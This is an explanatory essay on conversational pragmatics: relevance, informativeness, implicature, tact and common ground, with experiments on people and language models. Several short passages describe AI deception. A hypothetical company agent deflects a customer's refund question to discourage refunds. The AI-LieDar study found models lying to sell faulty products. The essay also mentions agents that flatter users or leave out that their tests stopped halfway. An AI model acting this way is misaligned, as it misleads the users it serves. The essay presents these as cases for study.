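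If the question is "Who did Mary invite?" and the only candidates are Alice and Grace, the complete answers are that she invited both, only Alice, only Grace, or neither. A remark is a partial answer if, together with the common ground, it rules out at least one of these. "Mary didn't invite Grace" rules out two of the four. On Roberts's definition, an assertion is relevant if it gives at least a partial answer to the question under discussion. A question is relevant if it is part of a strategy for answering that question, as "Did Mary invite Alice?" would be.

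The common ground matters because few remarks answer a question on their own. If people are discussing what seafood John will eat, "He's allergic to clams" is relevant only because they all assume that people avoid food they are allergic to.

Grice had worried about how the focus of relevance shifts during an exchange. In Roberts's account, it shifts as people take up questions and finish with them. To find out who ate what, they may first ask what Hilary ate, and to find that out, they may ask whether she ate bagels. Each new question goes on top of a stack. People remove it once they have answered it or decided that they can't, and then return to the question beneath it. They may also drop a question because it no longer matters. For example, if they are asking whether John is allergic to clams and someone mentions that he keeps kosher, they no longer need an answer, because he won't be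 eating clams.

Agha and Warstadt (2020) found a problem with this definition of relevance. Someone asks, "Should we cancel the picnic?", and gets the reply, "If it rains." The reply is plainly relevant, but it doesn't rule out either "yes" or "no". A yes-or-no question has only two complete answers, so ruling one out leaves the other, and by Roberts's definition any relevant assertion would have to settle it. Roberts lets only questions count as relevant because they raise a further question, so the definition can't be rescued by saying that the reply raises the question of whether it will rain. The reply seems useful because the organisers can use it to decide what to do once they have seen the forecast.

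The definition also treats all partial answers alike. If Alice's mother is asking because she wants to know whether Alice needs a lift, the partial answer "Mary didn't invite Grace" doesn't help her. Roberts acknowledges that people's practical goals generally guide which questions they pursue, but the definition of relevance doesn't include those goals.

### What a reply is worth

The philosopher Robert van Rooij proposed in 2003 that a good answer is one that helps the asker decide what to do. His measure comes from decision theory. The asker has several possible actions, *a*, and is uncertain which state of the world, *w*, she is in. Each action has some utility for her in each state, U(*a*, *w*), meaning how good the outcome would be for her. After a reply *r*, the expected utility of an action is the average of these values, weighted by how probable she now thinks each state is:

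EU(*a* | *r*) = Σ P(*w* | *r*) × U(*a*, *w*), summing over the states *w*.

If *a*₀ is the action that she would have chosen without the reply, the value of the reply is what she gains by being able to choose again:

V(*r*) = max EU(*a* | *r*) − EU(*a*₀ | *r*), taking the maximum over her possible actions.

Both terms use what she believes after the reply, so bad news can be valuable. If a driver learns that a bridge is closed, her prospects are worse than she thought, but she is better off than if she had driven to it.

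Suppose a customer asks a café for iced tea, which has sold out. The café still has iced coffee, worth 7 to her, and soda, worth 5. Leaving without a drink is worth 3. If the server just says "no" and she knows of nothing else on offer, she leaves. The table compares this with what she could do after a fuller reply. The right-hand columns are for a customer who avoids caffeine, had hoped for a herbal iced tea, and would rather leave than drink iced coffee.

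| Reply | Best outcome, drinks caffeine | Gain over a bare "no" | Best outcome, avoids caffeine | Gain over a bare "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No" | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| "No, but we have iced coffee" | 7 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| "No, but we have soda" | 5 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| "No, but we have iced coffee and soda" | 7 | 4 | 5 | 2 |

A bare "no" fully answers the customer's question, but a reply that goes further is more useful to her. Mentioning soda as well as iced coffee gives the customer who drinks caffeine more information than she needs, while soda is the only drink worth mentioning to the customer who doesn't. The question, the stock and the meanings of the words are the same in both cases, but Quantity and Relation require different replies.

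The server usually has to guess which kind of customer this is. Let *p* be the probability that she avoids caffeine, and suppose that each drink named lowers the answer's value to her by half a point. Naming only iced coffee is then worth 6.5 − 4*p* points on average, naming only soda 4.5, and naming both 6 − 2*p*. The server should name only iced coffee if *p* is below 1/4, only soda if it is above 3/4, and both in between. So the case for giving extra information is stronger when the speaker is less sure what the hearer wants.

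The same reasoning applies to how complete an answer should be. *The pragmatics of exhaustivity in embedded questions* describes van Rooij's theory, on which people's preference for an exhaustive answer depends on how useful such an answer is in the context. A tourist who asks where she can buy an Italian newspaper needs to know of only one nearby shop, but a distributor checking which shops stock the paper needs to know all of them.

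This measure works best when the asker has a definite choice to make. Grice compared information to money because people often give both without knowing what the recipient will use them for. He also noted that when people chat over the garden wall, their common aim may be only to share each other's passing interests. It is hard to see what would count as the best action in such a chat.

### How people and models answer

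People seem to answer with the asker's purpose in mind. In *Overinformative Question Answering by Humans and Machines* (Tsvilodub, Franke and colleagues, 2023), participants typed replies to yes-or-no questions in short scenes. In one, a café has no iced tea but has iced coffee, soda and Chardonnay. Across the scenes, participants most often offered only the closest substitute (here, iced coffee). They listed every option much less often, and hardly ever offered only the unrelated one (here, the wine).

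Participants in the first experiment may have just picked the alternative most like the requested item. In a second experiment, Tsvilodub and colleagues therefore kept the request and the alternatives the same and changed the reason for asking. For each purpose, another alternative was more useful than the one most like the requested item. Participants tended to offer the alternative that suited the asker's purpose, and their choice changed when the purpose did.

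The researchers also gave these scenes to language models, including GPT-3, a long-outdated OpenAI model. The table shows three of the reply types they counted in the second experiment.

| Who replied | Only the option best for the purpose | Every option | No alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 33% | 3% | 8% |
| GPT-3, no example | 6% | 42% | 0% |
| GPT-3, example of the reasoning only | 28% | 39% | 0% |
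| GPT-3, example answer only | 54% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-3, example of both | 45% | 9% | 0% |

In another third of their replies, people mentioned a related option that was not the best one, or some combination of the related options. But they almost never recited the whole list, which was GPT-3's most common reply when it had no example. An example answer changed GPT-3's replies far more than an explanation of why one option was relevant. The method of testing also mattered, as in Cho's tests of word pairs, because the replies that models wrote differed from those they assigned high probabilities. Tsvilodub, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Predictions from language models for multiple-choice tasks are not robust under variation*, likewise found that models' results on pragmatic tasks changed with the scoring method.

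Why would a model list everything? Tsvilodub and colleagues suggest that people may be more sensitive to effort. Participants had to type their replies, since the researchers had disabled copying from the scene, whereas the models faced no penalty for length. A later model of how people answer makes the role of this cost clearer. Hawkins, Tsvilodub and colleagues (2025), in *Relevant answers to polar questions*, combined van Rooij's idea with the rational speech act model. In outline, it works as follows:

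1. The asker has a decision problem, D, and chooses a question, *q*, whose likely answers would help with it.
2. The answerer works back from the question to the problem: P(D | *q*) ∝ P(*q* | D) × P(D). Someone who wanted iced coffee would probably have asked for it, so asking for iced tea is evidence that she wants iced tea.
3. The answerer scores each true reply by (1 − β) × its informativeness + β × its value for the asker's decision − a cost for each item it names, and tends to choose replies with higher scores.

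The documentation of Linglib, a code library on Hawkins's website, gives some of the numbers. People rated from 0 to 100 how much the asker would value each item. The requested item averaged about 96, the closest substitute 57, another item of the same kind 36, and the unrelated option 24. From such ratings, the model predicted that 62% of answerers would offer only the closest substitute, 22% would offer nothing, and fewer than 1% would list everything.

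In a simplified version of the model in Linglib, listing all three drinks scores 7.1 and naming only iced coffee scores 5.6, before any penalty for length. The full list is the best reply at this stage because the answerer can't be certain what the customer wants. Iced coffee scores higher only after the model subtracts about one point for each drink named. Longer replies take more effort to read, and an agent that ignores this will tend to say too much.

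The evidence for the model is weaker than it may look. Linglib gives the same numbers of participants and scenes for the iced-tea study as the 2023 experiment had, so the two datasets are probably not independent. The best-fitting value of β was 0.96 for those scenes but 0.29 for the pairs of scenes that differed only in the asker's purpose. The model can fit both sets of answers, but it doesn't explain why usefulness counts for so much less in the pairs, which the researchers designed to bring out its effect.

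### The main point of an utterance

A listener sometimes has to decide which part of an utterance to respond to. If someone says "The librarian, who likes pasta, is famous!", the natural reply is about the librarian's fame. A reply about pasta would be odd unless it began with something like "Hey, wait a minute". Linguists call the main point "at issue", and many define it as the part of the utterance that addresses the question under discussion.

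Kim and Misra (2025), in *Hey, wait a minute*, tested whether language models track this distinction. They split each of 300 sentences into two, such as "The librarian likes pasta" and "The librarian is famous", and had a model generate replies to each half. They then compared the probabilities the model assigned to these replies when they followed the original sentence. To check that models weren't just favouring replies to the half that came last, they repeated the test with sentences like "The librarian likes pasta and is famous", where both halves belong to the main point.

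Models favoured replies to the second half more strongly when the first half was an aside, and training to follow instructions strengthened this preference. Beginning the reply with "Hey, wait a minute" can turn people towards the aside, but in models it weakened the preference for the main point without consistently reversing it. The ten models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The sentences had no conversation before them, so a model could succeed by using their grammar, without keeping track of what anyone was trying to find out.

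### When the maxims clash

Grice used B's answer about the trip, "Somewhere in the South of France", as his example of a clash, in which a speaker can keep to one maxim only by breaking another. B breaks the maxim of Quantity to keep to the maxim of Quality, and A can work this out only by assuming that B would rather say too little than guess.

B could also say, "Near Nice, I think, but check", which gives A more to go on without claiming more than B knows. Whether this is better depends on A's plan. A hedged guess may be enough if A is only deciding whether to drive down the east or the west of the country, but if he is about to book a hotel, a wrong guess could cost him money.

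Speakers don't always put the maxim of quality first. A person whose watch shows 3:08 will often say that it is ten past three. The psychologist Jean-Baptiste van der Henst and colleagues studied this in 2002 by asking strangers the time and counting how many of the answers were multiples of five minutes. About a fifth of exact answers would be multiples of five by chance, and the researchers allowed for this. Nearly everyone with an analogue watch rounded, and so did more than half of those with a digital watch, who could have read out the exact figure with less effort. People therefore don't round only to save themselves effort.

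They rounded less when the asker needed more precision. Only about half of them rounded if the asker mentioned that his watch wasn't working properly, and so might want to set it. They were also less likely to round if he said he had an appointment within about 15 minutes than if it was later. Raymond Gibbs and Gregory Bryant reported similar rounding in 2008, and also studied the words and pauses around the times people gave. They argued that people use words such as "almost", and even "um", to help the asker interpret the answer.

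Van der Henst and colleagues concluded that relevance matters more to speakers than strict truthfulness. But what the speaker says may itself be approximate, as with "At six o'clock" in the dinner example, in which case someone who rounds has said nothing false. The experiments can't settle this, since people would round in the same circumstances either way. Plural nouns raise the same problem. If a storm is coming, "The windows are open" is a fair warning when only some of them are, but it would mislead someone who is about to paint all the frames. *Interpreting plural predication* explains such cases by what matters for the purposes of the conversation, and adds that hearers are nearly always somewhat unsure what those purposes are. Hearers interpret the sentence and work out the purpose together, using each to infer the other.

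In a 2023 study, Theodore Sumers and colleagues used a game in which truth and usefulness could conflict. Participants advised a tourist choosing between mushrooms whose value depended on features such as colour and pattern. A true statement could be useless, such as one about a kind of mushroom the tourist wouldn't come across, while a false one, such as an exaggeration of what spots were worth, could lead the tourist to the best mushroom available. Sumers and colleagues scored each statement by λ × its usefulness for the tourist's choice + (1 − λ) × its truthfulness, where λ is a number between 0 and 1. When the two conflicted, participants traded them off rather than consistently putting either first.

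This kind of trade-off is easier to defend in a game, where the speaker knows exactly which options the tourist will choose from. Outside the game, a false belief that helps someone make the right choice now can mislead them later. A speaker who doesn't know how the hearer will later use the information therefore has a practical reason to stay close to the truth, even if only usefulness matters.

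Ryan Liu and colleagues, including Sumers, ran these experiments on language models in 2024. They found that preference training made models both more honest and more helpful, while prompting them to reason step by step shifted them towards helpfulness and away from honesty. GPT-4 Turbo, then one of OpenAI's leading models, responded much as people did to how the researchers described the task and to the choice the listener faced. The findings may not hold for current models.

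*AI-LieDar* (2025), by Zhe Su and colleagues, tested a harsher conflict by instructing models to pursue goals that the truth would hinder, such as selling a product with a known fault. The models were truthful less than half the time. A falsehood here helped only the seller, whereas in the mushroom game it could help the person who heard it. It has to be clear whose purpose a reply should serve before an agent can weigh truth against usefulness.

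### When the parties want different things

Grice thought people could cooperate without sharing all their aims. Two people can help each other mend a car while each plans to drive off and leave the other stranded. For the moment, they both want the car to work, so each can expect the other to hand over the right screws. Cross-examination is a harder case, because the lawyer may want the witness to admit what the witness wants to conceal.

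The linguist Stephen Levinson argued in 1979 that exchanges belong to different "activity types", such as a lesson, a job interview or a trial, each with its own goals and limits on what people may contribute. The activity also affects what hearers may infer. When a teacher asks a class for the capital of France, the pupils can infer that she is testing them. A lawyer in cross-examination may already know the answer and ask only so that the jury will hear it. Levinson thought that in cross-examination neither side is likely to assume that the other is following the maxims, especially the maxim of Quantity.

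*Bronston v. United States*, the perjury case described earlier, depended on this point. Bronston was testifying at a bankruptcy hearing and had just truthfully told a creditor's lawyer that he had no Swiss bank accounts. The lawyer then asked, "Have you ever?", and Bronston gave his answer about the company's account. He had previously kept a personal account in Geneva for nearly five years.

If the question is whether Bronston himself had ever had an account, his reply is not even a partial answer in Roberts's terms, because it is compatible with both "yes" and "no". It becomes relevant only if the hearer takes it to imply "no", and hearers have reason to do that only if they assume Bronston is trying to answer the question. The Supreme Court accepted that people might well draw this inference in casual conversation, but did not accept that a lawyer questioning a witness was entitled to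 rely on it.

However, the Court considered the question as well as the literal meaning of the witness's answer. The trial judge had given the jury the example of a man who enters a shop fifty times in a day and, when asked how many times he went in, says five. The judge thought this technically true, since anyone who has gone in fifty times has also gone in five times. The Supreme Court doubted this, because the truth of an answer depends on the question it purports to answer. "Five" is a wrong answer to "How many times?", whereas Bronston's reply didn't answer the question he was asked. The decision therefore treats a witness who answers falsely more severely than one who avoids answering, even if both leave the court with a false belief.

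The purpose of the hearing arguably counts too, alongside the purposes of the lawyer and the witness. It was held to find out what money there was for Bronston's creditors, and witnesses customarily swear to tell the *whole* truth, which sounds much like a maxim of Quantity. Bronston plainly failed by that standard. But the Court was deciding what the state may punish as perjury, and a reply can be lawful even if it doesn't cooperate in finding the money.

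A lawyer can expect a hostile witness to be evasive, but a customer may not expect this of a company's conversational agent. Suppose the company instructs the agent to discourage refunds, and a customer asks whether she can have one. The agent replies that many customers prefer store credit. That may be true, but like Bronston's reply to the lawyer, it doesn't answer the question. The customer probably thinks the agent is there to help her, and has no reason to question the agent as a lawyer would question a witness.

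## What speakers expect of each other

The agent's remark about store credit misleads the customer partly because she expects an answer to her question. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel list "speaker expectations" among the things that determine what a maxim requires. The phrase could mean what hearers expect of the speaker or what a speaker expects of the reply.

Hearers usually have some idea of what a speaker knows, how carefully she chooses her words and whether she would rather be kind than frank. When a teacher tells the head teacher that "some passed" an exam, he takes her to mean that others failed if he believes she has seen every result, but he has no reason to if he believes she has seen only a few.

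The reply a speaker expects depends on the setting. A colleague who asks "How are you?" in a corridor wants a word or two, while a doctor who asks it wants to hear about symptoms. "Fine" is informative enough for the colleague, but a patient with chest pains who says it to the doctor withholds information the doctor needs. Both people usually know what kind of reply the question calls for, so a reply can suggest something just by being unusual. A colleague who hears "I'm still here" will probably ask what has happened.

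### What the speaker knows

The earlier calculation of what "some" implies assumed that the teacher knew how all three students had done. After she said that some had passed, the probability that all had passed fell to 1/9. Now suppose that she has seen only two of the three results, and that the head knows this. Goodman and Stuhlmüller (2013), in *Knowledge and Implicature*, extended the rational speech act model to cases like this one. Their listener considers everything that the speaker might have observed, *o*, and how likely she would be to use a word after each observation:

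S₁(*u* | *s*) = Σ P(*o* | *s*) × S₁(*u* | *o*), summing over the possible observations *o*.

As before, *s* is the number who passed and *u* is the word. The speaker judges each word by how informative it would be on average, given the results she still thinks possible. If a word would be false of any of those results, she never uses it. She therefore says only what she is sure of, which is a strict version of Grice's maxim against saying things without adequate evidence. With the words "none", "some" and "all", the calculation goes like this:

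1. The teacher can't be sure of "all" or "none" without the third result. She says "some" if at least one of the two results she has seen is a pass.
2. If two or three students passed, she must have seen at least one pass, so she is certain to say "some". If only one passed, the chance that she has seen that student's result is 2/3.
3. After "some", the results one, two and three have weights of 2/3, 1 and 1. These add up to 8/3, and dividing by that total gives 1/4, 3/8 and 3/8.

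| Students who passed | Speaker's probability of saying "some", two results seen | Listener, after "some", two results seen | Listener, after "some", all results seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 1/4 | 4/9 |
| 2 | 1 | 3/8 | 4/9 |
| 3 | 1 | 3/8 | 1/9 |

The probability that everyone passed is now 3/8, so "not all" no longer follows. This is slightly higher than the literal listener's 1/3, because if only one student had passed, the teacher might have missed that pass. Making her more eager to be informative, which lowered the earlier figure to 1/21, has no effect here, since "some" is the strongest word she can be sure is true.

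"Some" is therefore informative enough from a teacher who has seen two results, if the head knows she has seen only two. If he thinks she has seen them all, he will conclude somebody failed. In that case, she has to add something like "of the two I've seen". How much she needs to say depends on what he expects of her as well as on what she knows.

Linguists often divide this reasoning into two stages. *The Cost of the Epistemic Step* (Spychalska, Reimer and colleagues, 2021) explains that a hearer who is told that some passed can conclude only that the speaker doesn't believe that all did. To conclude that she believes some failed, he must also assume that she has a view on whether all passed. Linguists call this the competence assumption. Without it, he may decide that she doesn't know, as A did when B could say only that their friend lived somewhere in the South of France.

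Goodman and Stuhlmüller tested their model on 50 people. In one scenario, participants read that letters to Laura's company almost always contain cheques and that three letters had arrived that day. Laura then said how many letters she had looked at and that some of the letters contained cheques. Participants divided $100 in bets among the possible numbers of cheques. When Laura had looked at all three letters, they bet less on three cheques than on two. When she had looked at only one or two letters, those two bets did not differ significantly.

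For this comparison the researchers excluded answers from participants who doubted the set-up, leaving only 29 of the 50 in the condition where Laura had looked at two letters. Before these exclusions, participants in that condition had still bet an average of about $35 that she knew the exact total. Hearers evidently don't always accept a speaker's account of how much she knows. When the researchers included all the answers and allowed for each participant's doubts, the model still fitted well, with a correlation of 0.95 across the two experiments.

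Their other experiment, also with 50 people, used number words and found a subtler effect. When Laura had looked at two of the three letters and said that one contained a cheque, participants bet less on three cheques in total than on one, but no less on two than on one. A careful listener should reason this way, because Laura would have said "two" if both letters had contained cheques. One of them therefore didn't, but the letter she hadn't looked at might still contain one.

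In *Scalar Implicature is Sensitive to Contextual Alternatives*, Zhang, Bergen and colleagues (2023) repeated the test of "some" in four preregistered experiments. They also had some participants first read other sentences in which the speaker used number words, such as "2 of today's rooms have working smoke detectors". The table shows participants' average estimates of the probability that not all of the items had the property described.

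| Experiment | Saw some items, no number words | Saw some items, number words | Saw all items, no number words | Saw all items, number words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 45% | 62% | 60% |
| 2 | 45% | 52% | 65% | 62% |
| 3 | 44% | 54% | 61% | 68% |
| 4 | 45% | 50% | 63% | 61% |

The effect of knowledge appeared every time. Number words had a smaller, less consistent effect. Zhang and colleagues predicted that number words would strengthen the inference only when the speaker had seen some of the items, because someone who had looked at two letters and found two cheques could then have said "two". Experiments 2 and 4 supported this, the result of experiment 1 fell just short of significance, and in experiment 3 number words strengthened the inference whatever the speaker had seen.

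The basic model doesn't explain why hearers compare "some" with "all" and not with "two". Part of the reason may be that hearers notice which words a speaker tends to use.

Readers seem to take a speaker's knowledge into account quickly. In *Speaker Knowledge Influences The Comprehension Of Pragmatic Inferences* (Bergen and Grodner, 2012), participants read short passages one word at a time, at their own pace. In one passage, the narrator had either meticulously compiled an investment report or only skimmed it, and then said that some of the property investments had lost money. If the narrator had compiled the report, participants took roughly 20 milliseconds longer over "some" and the next few words, but they then read "The rest were successful" more quickly, presumably because they had already inferred that some of the investments had not lost money. When the passage said "only some", which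 states the limit explicitly, the narrator's knowledge made no difference.

The faster reading of "the rest" is a more dependable result than the delay at "some". In 2013, Stephen Politzer-Ahles and Robert Fiorentino varied the context in another way and found the faster reading again, but no delay.

On a rival account, the inference doesn't depend on what the speaker knows, because grammar alone can make "some" mean "only some". Spychalska and colleagues describe an experiment by Dieuleveut and colleagues that seems to support this. Participants could see that every card in a set was a heart, while a player could see only part of the set. Up to 45% of answers were that this player "cannot say" that some of the cards are hearts, although the statement was appropriate given what she knew. But participants may have worried that she would mislead the other player into thinking she had seen every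 card. They may also have found it hard to ignore having seen all the cards themselves.

### How the speaker usually talks

Hearers' expectations also affect Grice's rule against saying too much. If a table has only one cup on it, someone who asks for "the tall cup" has used a word she didn't need. People who hear "tall" therefore tend to look for an object that has a shorter counterpart. Grodner and Sedivy (2011) asked whether people would still do this with a speaker who often used unnecessary words, in *The Effect Of Speaker-Specific Information On Pragmatic Inferences*.

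Thirty-one participants followed recorded instructions to pick up and move objects while a camera tracked their eyes. A typical display contained a tall cup, a tall jug, an unrelated object, and either a short cup or a second unrelated object. Fifteen participants heard a speaker who talked normally. When asked for the tall cup, they settled on it sooner if the short cup was there, since a speaker who wanted the jug could just have said "the jug".

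The experimenters told the other 16 participants that the speaker had an impairment that caused language and social problems. This speaker called a toothbrush a hairbrush, sent objects to places that didn't exist, and added a needless description in 197 of the 234 cases where a plain noun would have been enough. The short cup made no difference for these participants, although they responded to the literal meaning of "tall" just as fast.

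The experiment was small, and the result for size words was significant when the researchers analysed it by participant but not by object. The result for materials, as in "the glass mug", was significant in both analyses, but only for how often participants glanced at the wrong object. The odd speaker also differed from the normal one in three ways at once, so the needless descriptions alone might not have produced the effect. Still, it makes sense that hearers infer nothing from an extra word if they think the speaker would have added it anyway.

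A speaker may also choose a weak word because she doesn't know the language well. In *Sins of omission are more likely to be forgiven in non-native speakers*, Fairchild and Papafragou (2018) asked 114 native English speakers to rate from 1 to 5 how much sense sentences such as "Some people have noses with two nostrils" made. They attributed half the sentences to Emma, a student from Boston, and half to Yuqi, a student from China. They described both as having strong accents, but participants only read the sentences, so neither was harder to follow.

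Sentences that used "some" where "all" was true had an average rating of 3.02 when they came from Yuqi and 2.85 when they came from Emma. Ratings of false sentences and of ordinary true ones did not depend on the speaker. Participants probably did not assume that Yuqi knew less about the world, because a separate group had judged the two students equally knowledgeable about the topics.

A second experiment, with 180 people, added Peiyao, who was also from China but had no Chinese accent. The "some" sentences averaged 2.86 for Yuqi, 2.73 for Peiyao and 2.66 for Emma, and the difference between Peiyao and Emma was not significant. Participants therefore seem to have made allowances for limited English rather than for the speaker's origin.

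These differences are at most a fifth of a point, so people make only a small allowance. Fairchild and Papafragou also found that the participants who marked Emma down most were the most lenient towards Yuqi. However, they measured leniency by subtracting Emma's rating from Yuqi's, which would produce some of that pattern even if the ratings varied at random.

### Tact

Speakers sometimes choose a weaker word to spare someone's feelings. If Denise tells a friend that some people hated his speech, he may well suspect that they all did. The psychologist Jean-François Bonnefon and colleagues reported in 2009 that people are less inclined to infer "not all" from a remark like this than from "Some people loved your speech". Participants still thought "some" was too weak if the speaker knew that everyone had hated the speech, but they also thought it was a kind thing to say.

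The exam example shows how much difference tact might make. Suppose a colleague who has seen all the results tells the teacher that some of her three students failed. If she expects him to be frank, the probability that all three failed is 1/9, as in the original calculation. If she knows that he never says "all" about bad news, he would have said "some" whether one, two or three had failed, and the probability is 1/3. If she thinks these two attitudes are equally likely, the probability is 5/21, or about 24%. So even if she is unsure whether he is being tactful, "some" is much weaker evidence that at least one student passed than it would be if she expected him to be frank.

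Tact may not be the whole explanation for Bonnefon's result. *Believing What You're Told* points out that his scenarios don't make clear that Denise knows what everyone in the audience thought. The paper's second study therefore describes her as knowledgeable, and has the listener say he would like to know the audience's reaction. Uncertainty about what Denise knows might matter more with bad news, because people who hated a speech are less likely to say so. Or the friend may understand that she means "not everyone hated it" but not believe her, in which case her remark would still carry the implicature.

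Erica Yoon and colleagues built tact into the rational speech act model in 2020. They modeled a speaker who wants to inform the listener, to make him feel good, and to seem both informative and kind. They also asked participants what someone with these aims would say about, for example, a bad poem. Participants often chose indirect negatives such as "It wasn't terrible". This avoids both claiming that the poem was good and saying outright that it was bad, and a poet who expects tact will probably understand that the speaker thought it was bad.

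People can change the answer they get by showing what kind they want. If a man who has just given a speech asks Denise whether she liked it, "I did" may be all he hopes for. If he adds that he is giving it again on Friday and wants to improve it, the same answer tells him too little, and Denise can be more critical without seeming unkind.

### Communities with different expectations

Communities may also differ in how much they expect speakers to tell them. The anthropologist Elinor Ochs Keenan argued this in 1976 from her fieldwork in Madagascar. In one example, someone asks a man where his mother is, and he answers that she is either in the house or at the market. English speakers would normally conclude that he doesn't know which. According to Keenan, Malagasy hearers don't usually draw this conclusion, because they don't expect speakers to meet their need for information. News is highly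 sought after, and people who have it gain prestige by keeping it to themselves. She concluded that the maxim of Quantity does not hold for Malagasy speakers and so is not universal.

Grice had never claimed that it was, as the linguist Ellen Prince pointed out in her reply, *Grice and Universality* (1982). She argued that a maxim can still hold among people who regularly break it. English speakers break the maxims all the time, and hearers draw many of their inferences from those cases. She thought that the man's questioner sees that he could have said more and has openly chosen not to. In Grice's terms, he is flouting the maxim or opting out of it. Otherwise, she argued, it is hard to see how keeping quiet could earn him any prestige. This isn't quite conclusive, because the questioner might already know that the man knows where his mother is, and so not need to work that out from his answer.

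In Keenan's other main example, someone asks how to open a door and is told, "If one doesn't open it from the inside, the door won't open." Prince noted that this would be true even of a permanently sealed door. If the questioner still concludes that the door will open from the inside, he must be assuming that the speaker meant to tell him something useful. But Keenan didn't report what the questioner believed, and Prince only supposed that he drew this conclusion.

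Keenan's critics can also appeal to the wording of the maxim, under which speakers need to give only as much information as the purposes of the exchange require. If everyone accepts that people needn't share news just because someone asks, "in the house or at the market" may be a sufficient answer. Malagasy speakers would then have the same maxim as everyone else but could satisfy it by sharing less news.

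This defence could excuse any amount of reticence after the fact. Prince mentions the linguist Anthony Kroch's 1972 complaint that Grice's terms are so vague that one could derive almost any implicature from any remark. To answer it, Grice's defenders would need evidence of the accepted purpose other than how much people say. They could check, for instance, whether questioners ask again or complain about the answers they get.

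The inferences hearers draw would help decide between Keenan's view and the view that Malagasy speakers have a lower standard for news. Prince lists inferences that people without a maxim of Quantity could not draw. They would not conclude from "Some people left early" that others stayed, or from "I'll give you five dollars if you mow the lawn" that they get nothing if they don't. If Malagasy hearers fail to draw such inferences even about things anyone can see, Keenan is right. If they draw them about everyday matters but not about closely guarded news, they have the maxim but hold speakers to a lower standard for news.

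Keenan herself observed that Malagasy speakers follow the maxim when the information is readily available, which favours the lower standard. But this shows only what speakers say, and a proper test would measure what hearers conclude. The experiment with Laura's letters could be adapted to do so by varying whether the letters' contents were public knowledge or private.

Withholding information can even depend on the listener expecting it. *Information withholding as a manipulative and collusive strategy in Nukulaelae gossip* (Besnier, 2008) describes how gossips on Nukulaelae, a Polynesian atoll, habitually leave out a piece of information and supply it once the listener asks. The speaker presumably expects the question, and the incomplete remark is informative enough to prompt it. The strategy would fail if listeners didn't notice that something was missing.

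### Machines as speakers

People who use a conversational agent also have to judge what it knows and how it chooses its words. Few experiments seem to have tested directly whether people draw the same implicatures from a sentence when they believe an AI produced it. *Speaker effects in language comprehension* (2024), a review of how a speaker's identity affects understanding, notes that researchers have paid limited attention to how people comprehend the language of artificial agents.

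The most relevant finding, which *Implicature in Interaction* (2025) cites from earlier work, is that people interpret implicatures differently depending on whether they see an AI as autonomous or as a tool. This would fit the experiments on human speakers, since someone who sees the AI as a tool has less reason to ask why it chose one word over another.

There is more evidence that people treat artificial partners differently in other ways. According to the 2024 review, people are more likely to reuse a partner's word when the partner is artificial than when it is human, perhaps because they expect a machine to understand less. In another 2024 study, by Yidan Yin and colleagues, AI-generated messages made recipients feel more "heard" than messages from people did, but recipients felt less heard when told that an AI had written the message. So a label can change how people respond to a message,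 though feeling heard is very different from inferring "not all".

Some critics would say that an agent can't implicate anything. Emily Bender and colleagues argued in 2021 that if one side of an exchange has no meaning to convey, the other side's sense of an implied meaning is an illusion. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) objects that this reasoning, taken far enough, would make all meaning depend on the interpreter, including the meaning of what people say. The paper draws on a distinction between what words mean and what a speaker means by them. Grice's implicatures belong to what a speaker means, so an agent with no intention to communicate might produce meaningful sentences but implicate nothing. A user could still infer "not all" when the agent says "some", and would be just as misled if the inference were false.

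The experiments on human speakers suggest some predictions about how people will interpret agents. If a coding agent reports that some of the tests failed, a programmer who thinks it ran every test should conclude that the others passed, but one who knows it stopped halfway should not. If an agent pads all its replies, users may learn to read nothing into an extra detail, as Grodner and Sedivy's participants did with the odd speaker's adjectives. And if users expect an agent to flatter them, they will learn little when it calls an essay "good". Researchers could test these predictions by presenting the same sentences with different descriptions of the speaker, as Fairchild and Papafragou did with Emma and Yuqi.

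## Assumed background knowledge

A coding agent that stopped its tests halfway can safely leave this out of its report only if it can count on the programmer already knowing. If the programmer knows but the agent can't tell, the agent still has to mention it. So how much a speaker needs to say depends on what both parties can treat as shared knowledge, as well as on what each of them knows.

### Knowing the same thing and knowing it together

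The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024) gives the example of Betty, who will be in town tomorrow. If she emails Fred and Barney separately, both men know she is coming, but neither knows that the other does. If she sends them a joint email, her visit is common ground between them, and Fred can ask Barney, "Shall we book a table for three?" If she had emailed them separately, Barney might well wonder who the third person was.

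The philosopher Robert Stalnaker did most to make the idea precise. In *Common Ground*, Stalnaker (2002) says that a proposition is common ground in a group if everyone accepts it for the purpose of the conversation, everyone believes that everyone accepts it, everyone believes that everyone believes this, and so on. Accepting a proposition means treating it as true for some reason. People usually do this because they believe it, but they may also do it for the sake of argument or to keep a plan simple.

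It is hard to believe that people actually think through every level in the "and so on". In the encyclopedia article *Common Ground* (2025), the psychologist Herbert Clark calculates that two people checking only the first four levels would have to consider 30 propositions, and a group of ten would have to consider over 11,000. Clark finds it more plausible that people rely on a shared basis, an idea from the philosopher David Lewis. If Ken and Maggy agree aloud to meet at the British Museum at noon, their agreement is evidence to each of them that both expect to be there, and neither has to work through the levels. Betty's joint email is the same kind of shared basis for Fred and Barney.

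Some of these bases come from belonging to the same community. Once two doctors know that they are both doctors, each can say "myocardial infarction" without explaining it. Other bases come from what particular people have experienced together, including their conversation so far. If Ken says that the museum is "over there", Maggy can understand him only if she saw where he was pointing.

Stalnaker and Clark give different accounts of how a remark enters the common ground. In Stalnaker's idealised account, a remark is like a power cut in a room with two people. Both notice it, and both know that the other has noticed. Clark emphasises that people mishear each other and change their minds in mid-sentence, so they have to establish together that a remark has been understood, which he calls grounding. In a conversation he quotes, Roger asks Nina whether she and her husband have a car. She checks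 by repeating "Have a car?" and says no only after he confirms it. People stop checking when they understand each other "well enough for current purposes". A nod may be enough for gossip, but someone taking down a phone number will probably read it back.

### Presupposition and accommodation

Speakers reveal what they take for granted by how they phrase things. In Stalnaker's example, Alice tells Bob that she can't come to a meeting because she has to pick up her sister at the airport. By phrasing it this way, she presupposes that she has a sister, meaning that she treats this as already accepted. Bob has never heard of a sister, but he accepts that she has one without objecting, which philosophers call accommodation.

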